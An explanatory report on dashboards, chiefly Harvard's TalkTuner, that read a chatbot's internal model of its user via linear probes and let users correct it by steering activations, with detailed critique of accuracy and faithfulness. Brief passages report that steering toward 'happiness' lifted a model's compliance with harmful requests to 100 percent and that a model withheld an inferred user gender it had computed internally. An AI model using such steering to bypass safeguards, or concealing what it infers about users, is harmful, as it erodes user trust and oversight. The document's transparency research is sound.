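# Dashboards that show and let users edit a chatbot's internal model of them

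## What a user-model dashboard is and where the idea came from

A user-model dashboard is a panel beside a chatbot conversation that shows what the chatbot's internal computations indicate about the user and lets the user change it. The main working example is TalkTuner, a prototype from Harvard University. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the prototype, which is built on Llama 2 Chat 13B, an openly available language model that Meta released in 2023 and that is small and old by current standards. The panel covers age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

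Suppose a man asks the chatbot what to wear to a friend's birthday party, one of the tasks that Chen and colleagues gave the people who tried the system. At the start of the conversation, all four attributes on the panel read "unknown". When the chatbot replies, the panel shows the most likely category for each attribute, with a confidence figure between 0 and 100 percent. In this example, the panel reads "female" and the answer recommends dresses. (One participant in the study had a similar experience, though he had told the chatbot nothing about his gender.) The user moves the cursor over the confidence bar for "male" and clicks the green arrow that appears on the right. This "pins" the attribute, which means the system now treats "male" as 100 percent certain. The chatbot rewrites its answer to include men's clothes, and the panel marks the attribute "Pinned". The user hasn't typed a correction,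 and the earlier messages are unchanged.

The panel in this example shows the wrong gender for the man, but its reading fits the answer, since a chatbot that recommends dresses is behaving as if it were advising a woman. A reading is accurate if it matches the user's real attribute, and faithful if it matches whatever actually shapes the chatbot's answer. Chen and colleagues saw several cases in their study where a reading was inaccurate but still matched the chatbot's behaviour. For someone trying to work out why the advice is bad, faithfulness is more useful than accuracy.

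### What the panel reads

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which does a round of arithmetic and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, each list has 5,120 entries. Every token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. TalkTuner takes its readings from the residual stream. By the later layers, the vector for the last token of a message contains much information about the whole conversation, because choosing the next word depends on that information.

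Nobody assigned any of the 5,120 numbers to gender or age, so researchers look for these attributes with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They fit the weights on conversations where they already know the user's gender or age. They deliberately keep the classifier simple because a large one might infer the user's gender from scraps of information about the text, whereas a weighted sum can do little more than pick up information that is already plain in the activations.

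Probes can also steer the model. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and adding a vector along that direction while the model is writing shifts the answer accordingly. TalkTuner does this when a user pins an attribute. The prototype uses one set of probes for display (the reading probes) and another for steering (the control probes).

All this depends on attributes lying along straight directions in the activations. The evidence for that is broad. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) list refusal, sentiment, truth, political beliefs and relations of space and time among the attributes researchers have found along such directions. They also warn that some features do not seem to be linear, and that steering can have side effects on unrelated behaviour.

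### What the internal user model is not

The internal user model is whatever the chatbot's activations encode about the person it is talking to. It exists only as numbers that the model computes as it processes the conversation, not as a file or profile, and those numbers can change from one message to the next.

The internal user model is different from stored memory, which is text about a user that a product saves and puts back into later conversations. It is also different from instructions the user has written, such as a note asking for short answers and vegetarian recipes. Memory and instructions are plain text that a person can read and delete. They affect the internal user model because the chatbot processes them along with the rest of its input. But the chatbot forms an internal user model after a message or two even if the user has no saved memory or instructions, as the man with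 the party invitation found.

Chen and colleagues give three reasons for steering the chatbot through the dashboard instead of typing a detail such as "I'm a man". First, personal details typed into the conversation stay in the record, which a provider may keep and train on. Second, chatbots lose track of such details as a conversation goes on (three participants noticed that the panel stopped reflecting what they had said at the start), and constant reminders slow the system down and use up the limited amount of text it can take in. Third, they argue that steering is more effective, but they rely on other groups' experiments with other properties, such as honesty, which are weak evidence that pinning "male" works better than saying so.

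The last thing a dashboard can be confused with is the chatbot's own answer when users ask what it thinks of them. Chen and colleagues put such questions to Llama 2 Chat in artificial conversations where they had set the user's attributes beforehand. It declined to state the user's gender in 88 percent of conversations, usually with a brief statement about not making assumptions, and declined to state socioeconomic status in 37 percent. The reading probes identified gender correctly in 94 percent of the test conversations and socioeconomic status in 97 percent. In one refusal that the researchers examined layer by layer, the intermediate layers indicated the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it.

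Much of this gap arises because the chatbot was trained to be reluctant to answer such questions. When the user asked directly, it gave the right gender only 10 percent of the time, even when told to pick one of the listed options and add nothing else. The figure rose to 69 percent when the researchers put the same kind of question in the system's voice, and to 86 percent when they forced the chatbot to begin its reply with "I think the gender of this user is". So for gender, a well-worded prompt recovers most of what the probe recovers. For age, the best prompt was right 60 percent of the time and the probe 98 percent. These results are for one model with its particular safety training, and a newer chatbot might answer more freely. But its answer would still be generated text, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models often give convincing but spurious accounts of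 their own output.

### The 2023 proposals

The idea began with a conversation with ChatGPT in 2023. According to Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, asked it in Portuguese what she should wear to a fancy work event. Portuguese often requires speakers to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used the masculine and recommended a suit. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to the feminine. She told Martin Wattenberg, her collaborator of two decades, and they wondered whether the system had an internal model of gender and what else it might be inferring about users.

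In May 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg published a short speculative essay, *The System Model and the User Model*. They noted that cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, and that people use these machines more safely because they can see part of their internal state. A chatbot shows its users only the conversation. The essay's closest comparison is a Tesla's touchscreen, which displays the car's model of the road ahead so that the driver can judge how far to trust it. Tesla's engineers designed that model, but Viégas and Wattenberg conjectured that neural networks form similar models during training without anyone designing them, and that researchers could learn to find these models and display them.

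The conjecture had some support. For instance, a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello was found to contain a representation of the board. But the essay also presents the opposing view, that a language model is a haphazard collection of statistics. It acknowledges that the Portuguese episode proves nothing by itself, because any text predictor that took enough of the conversation into account would probably switch gender at the mention of a dress. The proposal does not depend on the strong version of the conjecture, since a few readable representations may be worth displaying even if they are mixed with a mass of unreadable statistics.

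Two of these representations seemed important to them in nearly every application. One is the user model (this report's "internal user model"), which matters because advice depends on who is asking. A 53-year-old in London would want to know if the chatbot was giving fashion tips suited to a teenager in Cleveland, and knowing would be more urgent if the subject were medical or legal. The user model can also include something like a judgment of the user. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently told someone, "You have not been a good user."

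The system model is what the activations encode about the chatbot's own disposition. Bing had gone on to describe itself too, saying, "I have been a good Bing." Viégas and Wattenberg wanted to know whether a display could show that a system had shifted from factual writing to fiction, or was being deceptive. They avoided the term "self-model" because it hints at consciousness. TalkTuner has a panel for the user model but not for the system model.

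One objection is that a chatbot can already put anything into words, so it needs no dials. They replied that people have language too and still read each other's faces, and that there may be things about its internal state that a system cannot or will not express. The refusals that Chen and colleagues recorded a year later fit this second point fairly well. Another worry was that a malicious user could watch the readings while trying to push a chatbot into bad behaviour. They granted that this might happen, but compared the dashboard to a speedometer, which is worth having even though it tempts some drivers to see how fast the car will go. The comparison is loose, and they left the matter for further study.

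They did not expect the readings to be stable. When a Tesla is waiting at a stop light, the neighbouring cars on its screen sometimes jump between lanes, which is jarring but reminds the driver that the sensors are fallible. A reading that wavered between "adult" and "child" could similarly remind the user that the chatbot's model of them is fallible, and prompt them to clarify. They also did not think a dashboard should show everything it could. A programmer might not enjoy seeing an estimate of their own skill, and displaying a guess at gender raises other problems.

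Parts of this idea had precedents. Google offered explanations of why a person was seeing an advertisement, and the music service Pandora could describe the features of songs it expected a listener to like. Those explanations came on request and used categories that people had designed. The new idea was a live display of categories the network had formed in training. Viégas and Wattenberg said that they had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system.

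Evidence on the system side came within months. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out general methods for reading and controlling concepts inside a language model, mainly for AI safety. To locate honesty, they told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, recorded its activations each time, and found the main direction along which the two sets differed. With that direction, they could distinguish honest from dishonest conditions in over 90 percent of new examples. They also used it to build a lie detector that scores a reply token by token. When they subtracted the direction, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain claimed that the highest mountain was in the United States.

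They also applied the method to bias, on the same Llama 2 model that TalkTuner would use. Asked to describe patients with the disease sarcoidosis, the model made 97 percent of them female and 60 percent black women. When the researchers steered it against a "bias" direction, the figures fell to 55 and 13 percent. An indicator for immorality lit up at the phrase "use the gun" in harmless text, so a dashboard reading may reflect associations between words rather than what the model is about to do. Steering the model towards happiness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100 percent, so a dashboard control with a harmless-sounding label can also change behaviour that the label doesn't describe.

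Chen and colleagues, whose team included Viégas and Wattenberg, treat both 2023 works as proposals for showing a chatbot's internal state alongside its output, and note that neither tested how users would react. They tested this with TalkTuner. Nineteen people used an ordinary chat window, then a version with the panel, then one with the panel and its controls (the order of the tasks varied). The team did not claim that the panel was precise. They compared it to the first fuel gauges in cars, which swung wildly as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel left.

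In *Dashboards for AI*, an updated version of their essay, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) want dashboards to support control and regulation as well as display information. Their model for control is the artificial horizon and the altimeter, which made aircraft safer to fly. On regulation, they argue that a society can hardly agree on limits for a quantity nobody can see, and that speed limits work because cars have speedometers.

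### How few of these tools exist

Few dashboards of this kind exist. Huang and colleagues list eleven interfaces that let people work with the internals of neural networks. Most are for researchers and auditors. Circuit Tracer, for example, draws the chain of internal features that leads to an output and lets an expert alter them. Only three are for lay users. Two of those, Neural Transparency and its successor Multi-Turn Neural Transparency, display the chatbot's personality traits, so they cover the system rather than the user. The first predicts the traits from the instructions that configure a custom chatbot, and the second updates the display as the conversation proceeds. Neither lets the user change what it shows. The third, TalkTuner, is the only one of the eleven that shows a model of the user, and the only one of the three that lets users correct what it shows.

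The table gives examples and is not presented as complete, and one of its compilers, Catherine Yeh, also worked on TalkTuner, so a rival could be missing from it. Viégas and Wattenberg mention related displays from the start-up Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce, which let users control features of a chatbot but do not explicitly address the user model. Huang and colleagues describe a more ambitious successor, Latent Mirror, which is so far only a thought experiment. With it, a user who wondered why an assistant kept recommending low-sodium recipes and short walks could ask, and learn that the system had inferred a chronic illness from a symptom mentioned once, months earlier.

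## Reading a user's attributes from the model's activations

Chen and colleagues needed conversations labelled with the user's attributes to fit their probes. They found no such collection of real chatbot conversations, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat itself to generate them. Each model wrote both sides of conversations between a chatbot and a user with an assigned attribute. The instruction for gender specified a male or female user and included the sentence "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The models produced 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns. Of these, 4,000 were for age, 2,400 for gender, 4,500 for education and 3,000 for socioeconomic status.

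The team checked these conversations with GPT-4, a stronger model, rather than by hand. GPT-4 guessed the user's attribute from each conversation, and its guess matched the assigned label for 88 percent of the age conversations, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status. Most of the disagreements about age were between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. There is no figure for education because GPT-4 could not determine the level unless the user stated it outright, and it confused middle school with high school.

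Chen and colleagues originally included a non-binary category in the gender conversations, but dropped it after finding that both the conversations and the resulting probes mixed up non-binary identity with sexual orientation. "Male" and "female" still have separate probes, so the panel can in principle show that a user seems to be neither, or strongly both.

### From activations to a percentage

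To read an attribute, the system adds an unfinished chatbot reply after the user's latest message. Each attribute has its own wording, such as "I think the gender of this user is" for gender. The probe then reads the residual stream at the last token, "is", just before the model would name a gender.

Every category has a separate probe, which learns to tell that category from all the others in its attribute (a "one-versus-rest" arrangement). One probe separates older adults from everyone younger, for instance, and another separates children from everyone older. With four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three of socioeconomic status, that makes twelve probes at each layer. Each of them computes

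p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x₅₁₂₀θ₅₁₂₀.

Here the x's are the 5,120 activations and the θ's are the probe's weights. Training adjusts the weights to make p high for conversations in the category and low for the rest. It also penalizes large weights so that the probe relies less on quirks of the training examples.

Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the "male" probe had weights of 0.6, −0.1 and 0.2. The sum s would be 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.4, which the formula would turn into 0.80, and the panel would display 80 percent. A sum of zero would give 50 percent, and −1.4 would give 20 percent.

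The percentages within an attribute need not add up to 100, because each probe computes a separate sum with its own weights. If the "female" probe's sum were −0.2 for the same conversation, it would give 45 percent, and the two percentages would total 125. By default the panel shows only the top category, so a user would see "male, 80 percent" and would have to open a menu to see "female, 45 percent."

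A reading of 80 percent also may not be right four times out of five. It might be roughly that accurate for conversations like the ones in the training set, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The weights reflect the mix of users in the training data, where children are as common as adults, and how strongly the role-playing models hinted at their attributes. Real users come in different proportions and say less about themselves. Chen and colleagues report how often the probes picked the right category, but we can't tell from that whether readings of 80 percent were right 80 percent of the time.

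### How accurate the readings are

Chen and colleagues held out a fifth of the conversations for testing. At the best layer, the reading probes' accuracy on these conversations ranged from 94 percent for gender to 98 percent for age. Choosing the best layer using the same conversations slightly inflates these scores. Accuracy levelled off at around 300 to 500 training conversations per category, so the probes did not need the whole dataset.

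Language models generated all of those conversations. To test the probes on human writing, the team used PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments from users who had displayed their gender in the tag beside their username. They put five comments from each of 3,044 users into a message to the chatbot and applied the gender probe without retraining it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for men and for women, was 85 percent. That is a considerable drop from 94 percent, but well above the 50 percent that guessing would give. The test covers only one of the four attributes, and Reddit comments differ from the messages people send a chatbot, such as requests for travel advice. With the people who tried the dashboard, accuracy averaged 78 percent after six turns.

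The probes were also more accurate than asking the chatbot, which usually refused to state the user's gender. For education, no wording of the question that Chen and colleagues tried got the right answer more than 60 percent of the time. Even when they wrote the start of its reply, the chatbot sometimes continued with "neutral", "not specified" or a blank space, despite clear cues in the conversation. They examined one refusal layer by layer using the logit lens, a technique that converts an intermediate layer's activations into a next word as if that layer were the last.

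That one refusal seems to show that the probes can uncover information that the chatbot's replies leave out, since the correct gender appeared in the intermediate layers but not in the reply. The general gap in accuracy is weaker evidence, because the probes learned from thousands of labelled conversations how the role-playing models portray, say, a user with "some schooling", while the chatbot had to answer without any examples.

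### Whether the probes have found a user model

Chen and colleagues take their results as evidence that the chatbot has an internal model of its user. This is true only if a probe can decode the user's attribute from the activations, the activations contain more than a record of words that hint at the attribute, and the chatbot uses the information when it answers. The accuracy scores establish the first condition but are much weaker evidence for the other two.

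Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on TalkTuner's released conversations. The classifier involves no language model and uses only which words, pairs of words and short strings of letters appear in the text. The table compares its accuracy with that of the reading probes and of the best prompt Chen and colleagues found.

| Attribute | Guessing | Best prompt | Reading probe | Word patterns alone |
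|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 86% | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 33% | 60% | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 77% | 97% | 96% |

The differences between the last two columns are all within the margin of error. The word-pattern classifier also beats every prompt, which supports the suspicion that the probes beat prompting largely because they were trained on labelled examples. Most surprisingly, the classifier identifies a user's education correctly 97 percent of the time using only counts of words and letters, though GPT-4 often couldn't tell it from the conversation. My guess is that the classifier picks up phrasing that goes with each label, but training on the labels would also have taught it where the team drew the line between middle school and high school, a distinction GPT-4 had trouble with.

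Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out an internal user model, because the role-playing models were told to make the attribute apparent. Some other well-known probes do pass the same test. One that detects whether a statement is true was trained on comparisons of numbers and was 97 percent accurate on Spanish–English translations, where predictions from word patterns were no better than chance.

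Chen and colleagues address this concern by noting that accuracy generally rises from layer to layer, which suggests to them that the probe isn't simply picking up the raw text. But the probe always reads the vector for the token "is", which in the earliest layers contains little information from the preceding conversation. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the model were only copying information about words that reveal the user's attributes to that token.

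The activations cannot contain more information about the user than the conversation does, since the model computes them from the conversation. A user model worth the name would be a common signal that the chatbot derives from many different cues, so that a mention of a husband and a taste in films both change the same quantity. A probe that reads such a signal should lose less accuracy than a word-pattern classifier when the vocabulary changes. When Garg trained the word-pattern classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2 Chat's, its accuracy for gender fell to 76 percent. The reading probe reached 85 percent on Reddit comments, which differ even more from its training data. This is the best evidence in TalkTuner's own results that the probe uses more than vocabulary, but it is not conclusive, because Garg's figures do not include a word-pattern score for those comments.

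### Whether the chatbot uses what the probe reads

A model can also encode a user attribute that has no effect on its output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) describes an experiment on messages that ended with a man's or a woman's name. Probes identified the gender of the name with up to 72 percent accuracy, but the name did not affect the model's responses. The experiment also varied the style of the messages, using wording associated with women or with men. Probes could decode the style almost perfectly, and it did affect the responses. A dashboard that displayed the gender of the name would have drawn the user's attention to something irrelevant to the responses.

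To show that an attribute matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes, as Chen and colleagues did by steering. But successful steering does not establish that the guess TalkTuner displays affected the answer. The sentence "I think the gender of this user is" is not part of the conversation the chatbot answers, and it may prompt the model to make a guess it would never have made otherwise. The panel would then show a guess that the model did compute but that played no part in its advice.

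The control probes partly address this concern. They read the last token of the user's message, with no added sentence, and still identify the attributes in 91 to 96 percent of the test conversations, so the information is available when the chatbot begins its reply. But Garg's objection applies here too, since all four control probes score slightly below the word-pattern classifier. On the Reddit comments, the control probe for gender reached only 70 percent, compared with 85 percent for the reading probe. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the control probe had not been trained on requests of this kind, whereas the reading probe's task stayed the same. The gap is also consistent with the added sentence producing part of the guess.

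Tracing the computation neuron by neuron might settle this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has a model fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style information box for an invented user who likes the gym and lifting heavy weights, and identifies neurons that contribute to the model's choice. This goes beyond decoding because it follows the inference through to an output. But the gender field prompts the model to guess as directly as TalkTuner's sentence does, and the paper leaves further study of user modelling to future work. It would be more relevant to trace how the mention of the gym affects the model's recommendation for a novel or a pair of shoes.

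### Accuracy and faithfulness

A reading that is accurate about the user but unfaithful to what shaped the chatbot's answer can be worse than no reading. For example, if a woman asks for an exercise plan and the chatbot writes one for a man while the panel shows "female", the panel is right about her but misleads her about what shaped the plan.

Researchers can measure accuracy by asking the user, but to measure faithfulness they need independent evidence of how the chatbot is treating the user. TalkTuner's training did not use any. The probes learned to predict the attribute that the researchers had assigned to each invented user. If the chatbot took an invented woman for a man, training would still have pushed the probe towards "female", and the validation score would have counted "male" as an error. Training therefore did not ensure that the probes were faithful, but they can be in practice.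 The participant who received unwanted suggestions of dresses saw a panel that was wrong about him but matched how the chatbot was treating him.

In later work, *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2025) changed the target to what they call the model's revealed belief, the user attribute that its answers imply. For example, suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. If the model quotes the rate against the euro, its answer implies that the user lives somewhere that uses the euro. To collect such evidence, the researchers asked the model follow-up questions, such as where to renew a driving licence, and had a second model judge which attribute the answers implied.

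The questions themselves can bias the result. When the team asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. On real conversations, the team found only two questions that worked well enough, one asking for a Wikipedia information box and the other for an obituary. These worked only for gender and only on the smaller of the team's two models.

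In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model directly about the user, using multiple-choice questions to avoid refusals. They record the probability the model gives each option and average over different wordings and orders of the options. They cover 13 attributes, from gender and income to emotional state and trust in AI, on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3.

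Their next step partly addresses the problem of the added sentence. They compress the activations at the end of the conversation, before any question about the user, into 128 numbers. They then add those numbers, through a learned mapping, to the activations of a second copy of the same model, which receives the multiple-choice question but not the conversation. Training adjusts the compression and the mapping until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. The second copy gets information about the user only through the 128 numbers, so the conversation alone left enough in the activations to support the guess. The model may still turn this information into a guess only when a question calls for one, and Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs may depend on how they elicit them.

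They also compared two ways of training an ordinary linear probe. The first used artificial prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user, followed by an unrelated task. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, using a measure that weights every category equally, and between 0.39 and 0.43 on the conversations from which the team had elicited the model's beliefs. Probes trained on those beliefs scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the artificial prompts.

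Part of that drop may come from the change of target, since the probes were trained to recover a planted cue and then scored against the model's own assessment of the user. Also, only a little under half of the "natural" conversations are real chats, and the rest are adversarial prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Still, a probe that scores almost perfectly on invented users may be poor at detecting what a model infers about a person who hasn't stated their attributes. TalkTuner's training data fall between these two cases because they use whole conversations instead of a single opening cue, but the users were written to display their attribute.

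Both projects also found that the models make assumptions about users who have revealed nothing about themselves. Choi and colleagues had to correct for a tendency to assume that users are American. Holmov and colleagues averaged the 128 numbers over all their conversations and decoded the result. For all three models, the decoded user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with low confidence. They think the conversations they used probably influenced this result. TalkTuner's panel sensibly shows "unknown" before the user has typed anything, but a model's answers may already lean towards a default user at that stage.

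### Decoders that describe activations in words

A probe can report only on the categories it was trained for. If a chatbot's advice depends on its belief that the user was recently bereaved, a dashboard that covers only four demographic attributes will not show it. A newer approach passes the activations to a second language model, the decoder, which answers questions about them in ordinary language. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced this approach by training a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers, the way developers train models to answer questions about images.

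Choi and colleagues applied the method to users. They wrote prompts covering 80 attributes and kept the prompts where the model's answers showed that it had picked up the attribute. They then trained decoders for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on up to 109,000 examples. They left six attributes out of the training, including gender, age group and religion, and the decoders could still answer questions about them. A dashboard using such decoders could let users ask about attributes its designers had not thought of.

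The most informative test used PRISM, a set of real conversations with people who had also filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder identified their gender correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for asking the model directly. Both figures are far below TalkTuner's 94 percent, probably because real people leave fewer clues than invented ones. But the decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' true gender did. So it matched the model's beliefs more often than the users' actual gender, as a faithful display should. The result covers one attribute on one small model, with revealed beliefs drawn from the information-box and obituary questions.

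A decoder brings back a problem that linear probes were meant to avoid. Because it is a capable language model, it might infer the user's gender itself from traces of the conversation in the activations, and its answer would sound the same as if it had read the chatbot's own inference. Researchers can partly guard against this by checking whether the decoder's answers agree with the chatbot's behaviour, and whether editing the activations changes both together. Choi and colleagues also ran the second check, with some success.

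Since then, researchers have made decoders more general. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* are models trained on several kinds of question with the aim of answering any query about another model's activations. Natural Language Autoencoders, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, train two models together without questions and answers. One describes a set of activations in writing, the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone, and both are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate. The researchers applied this method to three of Anthropic's Claude models, including Opus 4.6, and the descriptions included user traits such as gender. Reading a chatbot's model of the user is therefore no longer limited to small open models like TalkTuner's, at least for a company with access to its own model's activations.

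The training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activations, but does not explicitly reward it for being faithful or even readable. A fluent sentence such as "the user is probably an elderly widow" could persuade a reader more than a bar that hovers around 62 percent, even when it has no better evidence behind it. According to Huang and colleagues, the interfaces that use these methods so far are mainly for expert auditors, who can check a description against other evidence before believing it.

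## Correcting the attributes by steering the activations

When a user pins "male", TalkTuner leaves the text of the conversation alone and alters the activations from which the model produces its next answer. Llama 2 Chat 13B has 40 layers. At each of layers 20 to 29, the system replaces the last token's activations, x, with

x′ = x + N·v,

where v is the weight vector of the control probe for "male" and N is the strength of the steering, which Chen and colleagues set to 8. The next layer then works from x′ as if the model had computed it. Once the model has chosen a token, that token becomes the last one, so the system adds the vector to its activations as well, and it goes on doing so until the answer ends. The activations of the user's earlier messages stay the same. Whatever made the chatbot take the user for a woman is therefore still in place, and the added vector has to outweigh it.

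Suppose there were only two activations, −3 and −1, and the "male" probe had weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum would be −1.8 − 0.8 = −2.6, which the probe would turn into 7 percent. Steering with N = 8 adds 4.8 to the first activation and 6.4 to the second, which makes them 1.8 and 5.4. The weighted sum is now 1.08 + 4.32 = 5.4, and the probe gives 99.5 percent.

This example uses one direction both to push the activations and to measure the result, whereas TalkTuner pushes along the control probe's direction and measures along the reading probe's.

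### Whether steering changes the answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether the added vectors affect the chatbot's advice, using 30 questions for each attribute. The chatbot answered each question twice, and they steered it towards a different group each time. GPT-4 then read both answers and chose which one suited which group, so guessing would be right half the time. It chose correctly on 93 to 100 percent of the questions with the control probes' vectors, depending on the attribute, and on 80 to 93 percent with the reading probes' vectors. Guessing would produce even the lowest score, 24 out of 30, less than once in a thousand tests.

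Steering can change the chatbot's answers to practical questions. When Chen and colleagues steered it towards different socioeconomic statuses, for instance, it gave different answers to a question about flights to Hawaii. As they increased the steering strength, N, for an upper-class user, it recommended more expensive apartments in New York and more expensive cars. This graded response is evidence that the vector does more than disrupt the model, since disruption alone would be unlikely to raise prices step by step.

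Thirty questions are enough to show that steering has an effect, but too few to measure how reliable it is. A score of 28 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate between about 79 and 98 percent. The forced choice also doesn't measure the size of the effect, because GPT-4 had to match the answers to the groups even if the answers differed by a single word. One of the two vectors could have produced the whole difference while the other did nothing. Because GPT-4 relied on its own associations with each group, a heavily stereotyped answer would also have been easier to match than a tactful one.

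A high score therefore doesn't mean the steered answer is better for the user. The test also doesn't measure how well steering works late in a long conversation full of contrary cues, when users are most likely to use the control.

### Why the better classifier steers worse

The reading probes identify the user's attributes slightly more accurately than the control probes, but they don't steer the chatbot better on any of the four. Zou and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in their work on a model's representations of itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reading probe's vector pushes the activations out of distribution, to values that the model doesn't normally produce and has not learned to use.

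This can happen because a classifier only has to separate two groups, whereas steering has to move activations from one group to where the other group's lie. For example, if women's activations clustered around (0, 0) and men's around (4, 4), but the second number was noisy, a classifier would do well to rely on the first number and ignore the second. Steering along its weights would then move a woman's activations from (0, 0) to (4, 0). The classifier would label these as a man's, though nobody's activations are normally found there. Position also matters, because the control probe learned its weights at the point where an answer begins, while the reading probe learned them where the model was about to name a gender.

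Later work also found that vectors that detect a concept well can steer it poorly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Linear probes were among the best detectors, with an average score of 0.940 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But their weight vectors scored only 0.098 out of 2 for steering, the second-lowest result of any method. A simpler vector, the average activations with the concept minus the average without it, detected concepts about as well (0.942) and steered more than twice as well (0.239). TalkTuner's control probes are also linear, so moving them to a better token may have solved only part of the problem.

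### What a pinned 100 percent means

Before the user clicks the arrow, the bar is an estimate of what the chatbot has inferred. After the click, TalkTuner shows "male" as 100 percent certain. That figure is best understood as a record of what the user asked for, because the click gives the model no new evidence. The formula behind the readings also approaches 100 percent without ever reaching it, although a rounded 99.6 would look the same.

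The steering adds the same amount wherever the activations start, so it doesn't set the model's belief to a particular level. In the two-number example, it raised the sum from −2.6 to 5.4. If the probe had already given 88 percent, with a sum of 2, the same click would have raised the sum to 10, far more than the correction needed. A man whom the chatbot had already identified as probably male might then get advice suited to an exaggerated version of a man. Another form of steering, which Wu and colleagues call clamping, avoids this by moving the activations to a chosen value along the direction.

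A new reading taken while the steering is on is only weak evidence that a correction has worked, and the chatbot's answers are better evidence. When the system adds N·v to the activations, the weighted sum of any other probe with weights w changes by N times v·w, the overlap between the two directions. If the reading probe's weights in the example were 1 and 0, this addition alone would raise its output from 5 to 86 percent, whether or not the answer changed. If its weights were 0.8 and −0.6, at right angles to the control direction, its output would stay at 14 percent even if the answer changed completely.

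The same arithmetic applies across attributes. TalkTuner assumes they are independent, so that a user can pin one without changing the others. But wealth and education go together in much of the text a language model learns from, so their directions may well overlap. If the overlap were 0.3, pinning "high" socioeconomic status at N = 8 would add 2.4 to the sum of the probe for a college education, enough to raise the probe's output from 50 to 92 percent without the user knowing.

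### Steering compared with telling the chatbot in words

Chen and colleagues prefer steering to a typed correction because they expect it to work better, keep personal details out of the record, and last as the conversation grows. Most later evidence is about whether steering works better, and much of it favours telling the model in words.

In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues steered models towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models answered ordinary instructions. A second language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. The comparison was a written prompt placed before the instruction. Prompting averaged 0.894, while the best steering method, which trains its vector for detection and steering together,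 averaged 0.543. On the larger model, prompting rose to about 1.07, and that steering method beat the other vectors but still fell well short of prompting. With every steering method, stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions.

The probes' score of 0.098 isn't directly comparable with TalkTuner's 93 to 100 percent because the tests were different. Wu and colleagues steered at one layer, towards concepts that were often narrow and tied to particular words, and gave no credit for an answer that included the concept but ignored the request. Chen and colleagues steered at ten layers and only checked which of two answers suited a broad group. Changing a chatbot's model of its user is also a different task from making it mention a bridge. The low score is therefore a reason to be cautious about steering with vectors taken from probes, but it doesn't show how often pinning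 "male" fails.

Two later papers compared steering with prompting. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested several kinds of behaviour. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 that Llama 3.1 8B reached with a prompt. On speaking as a public figure, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The paper's explanation is that a vector can strengthen or weaken a disposition but struggles to supply knowledge or a coherent identity that the context has not already evoked. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting was better overall, but that steering could match or beat it on the broadest targets and fell further behind as targets became more specific.

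TalkTuner's broad categories are in its favour, since "male" or "college education" is closer to a general disposition than to the identity of a particular public figure. But these comparisons involve steering the chatbot's own behaviour, whereas a dashboard has to steer the chatbot's model of the user. A user who wants the chatbot to take account of specific details, such as being a retired nurse with a bad knee, would probably do better to type them.

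Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap with prompting. TalkTuner adds the same vector at the same strength to every token of the answer, but Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained small models to imitate this effect by estimating from the activations how strongly to steer each token. These models outperformed existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench* and on steering towards personas.

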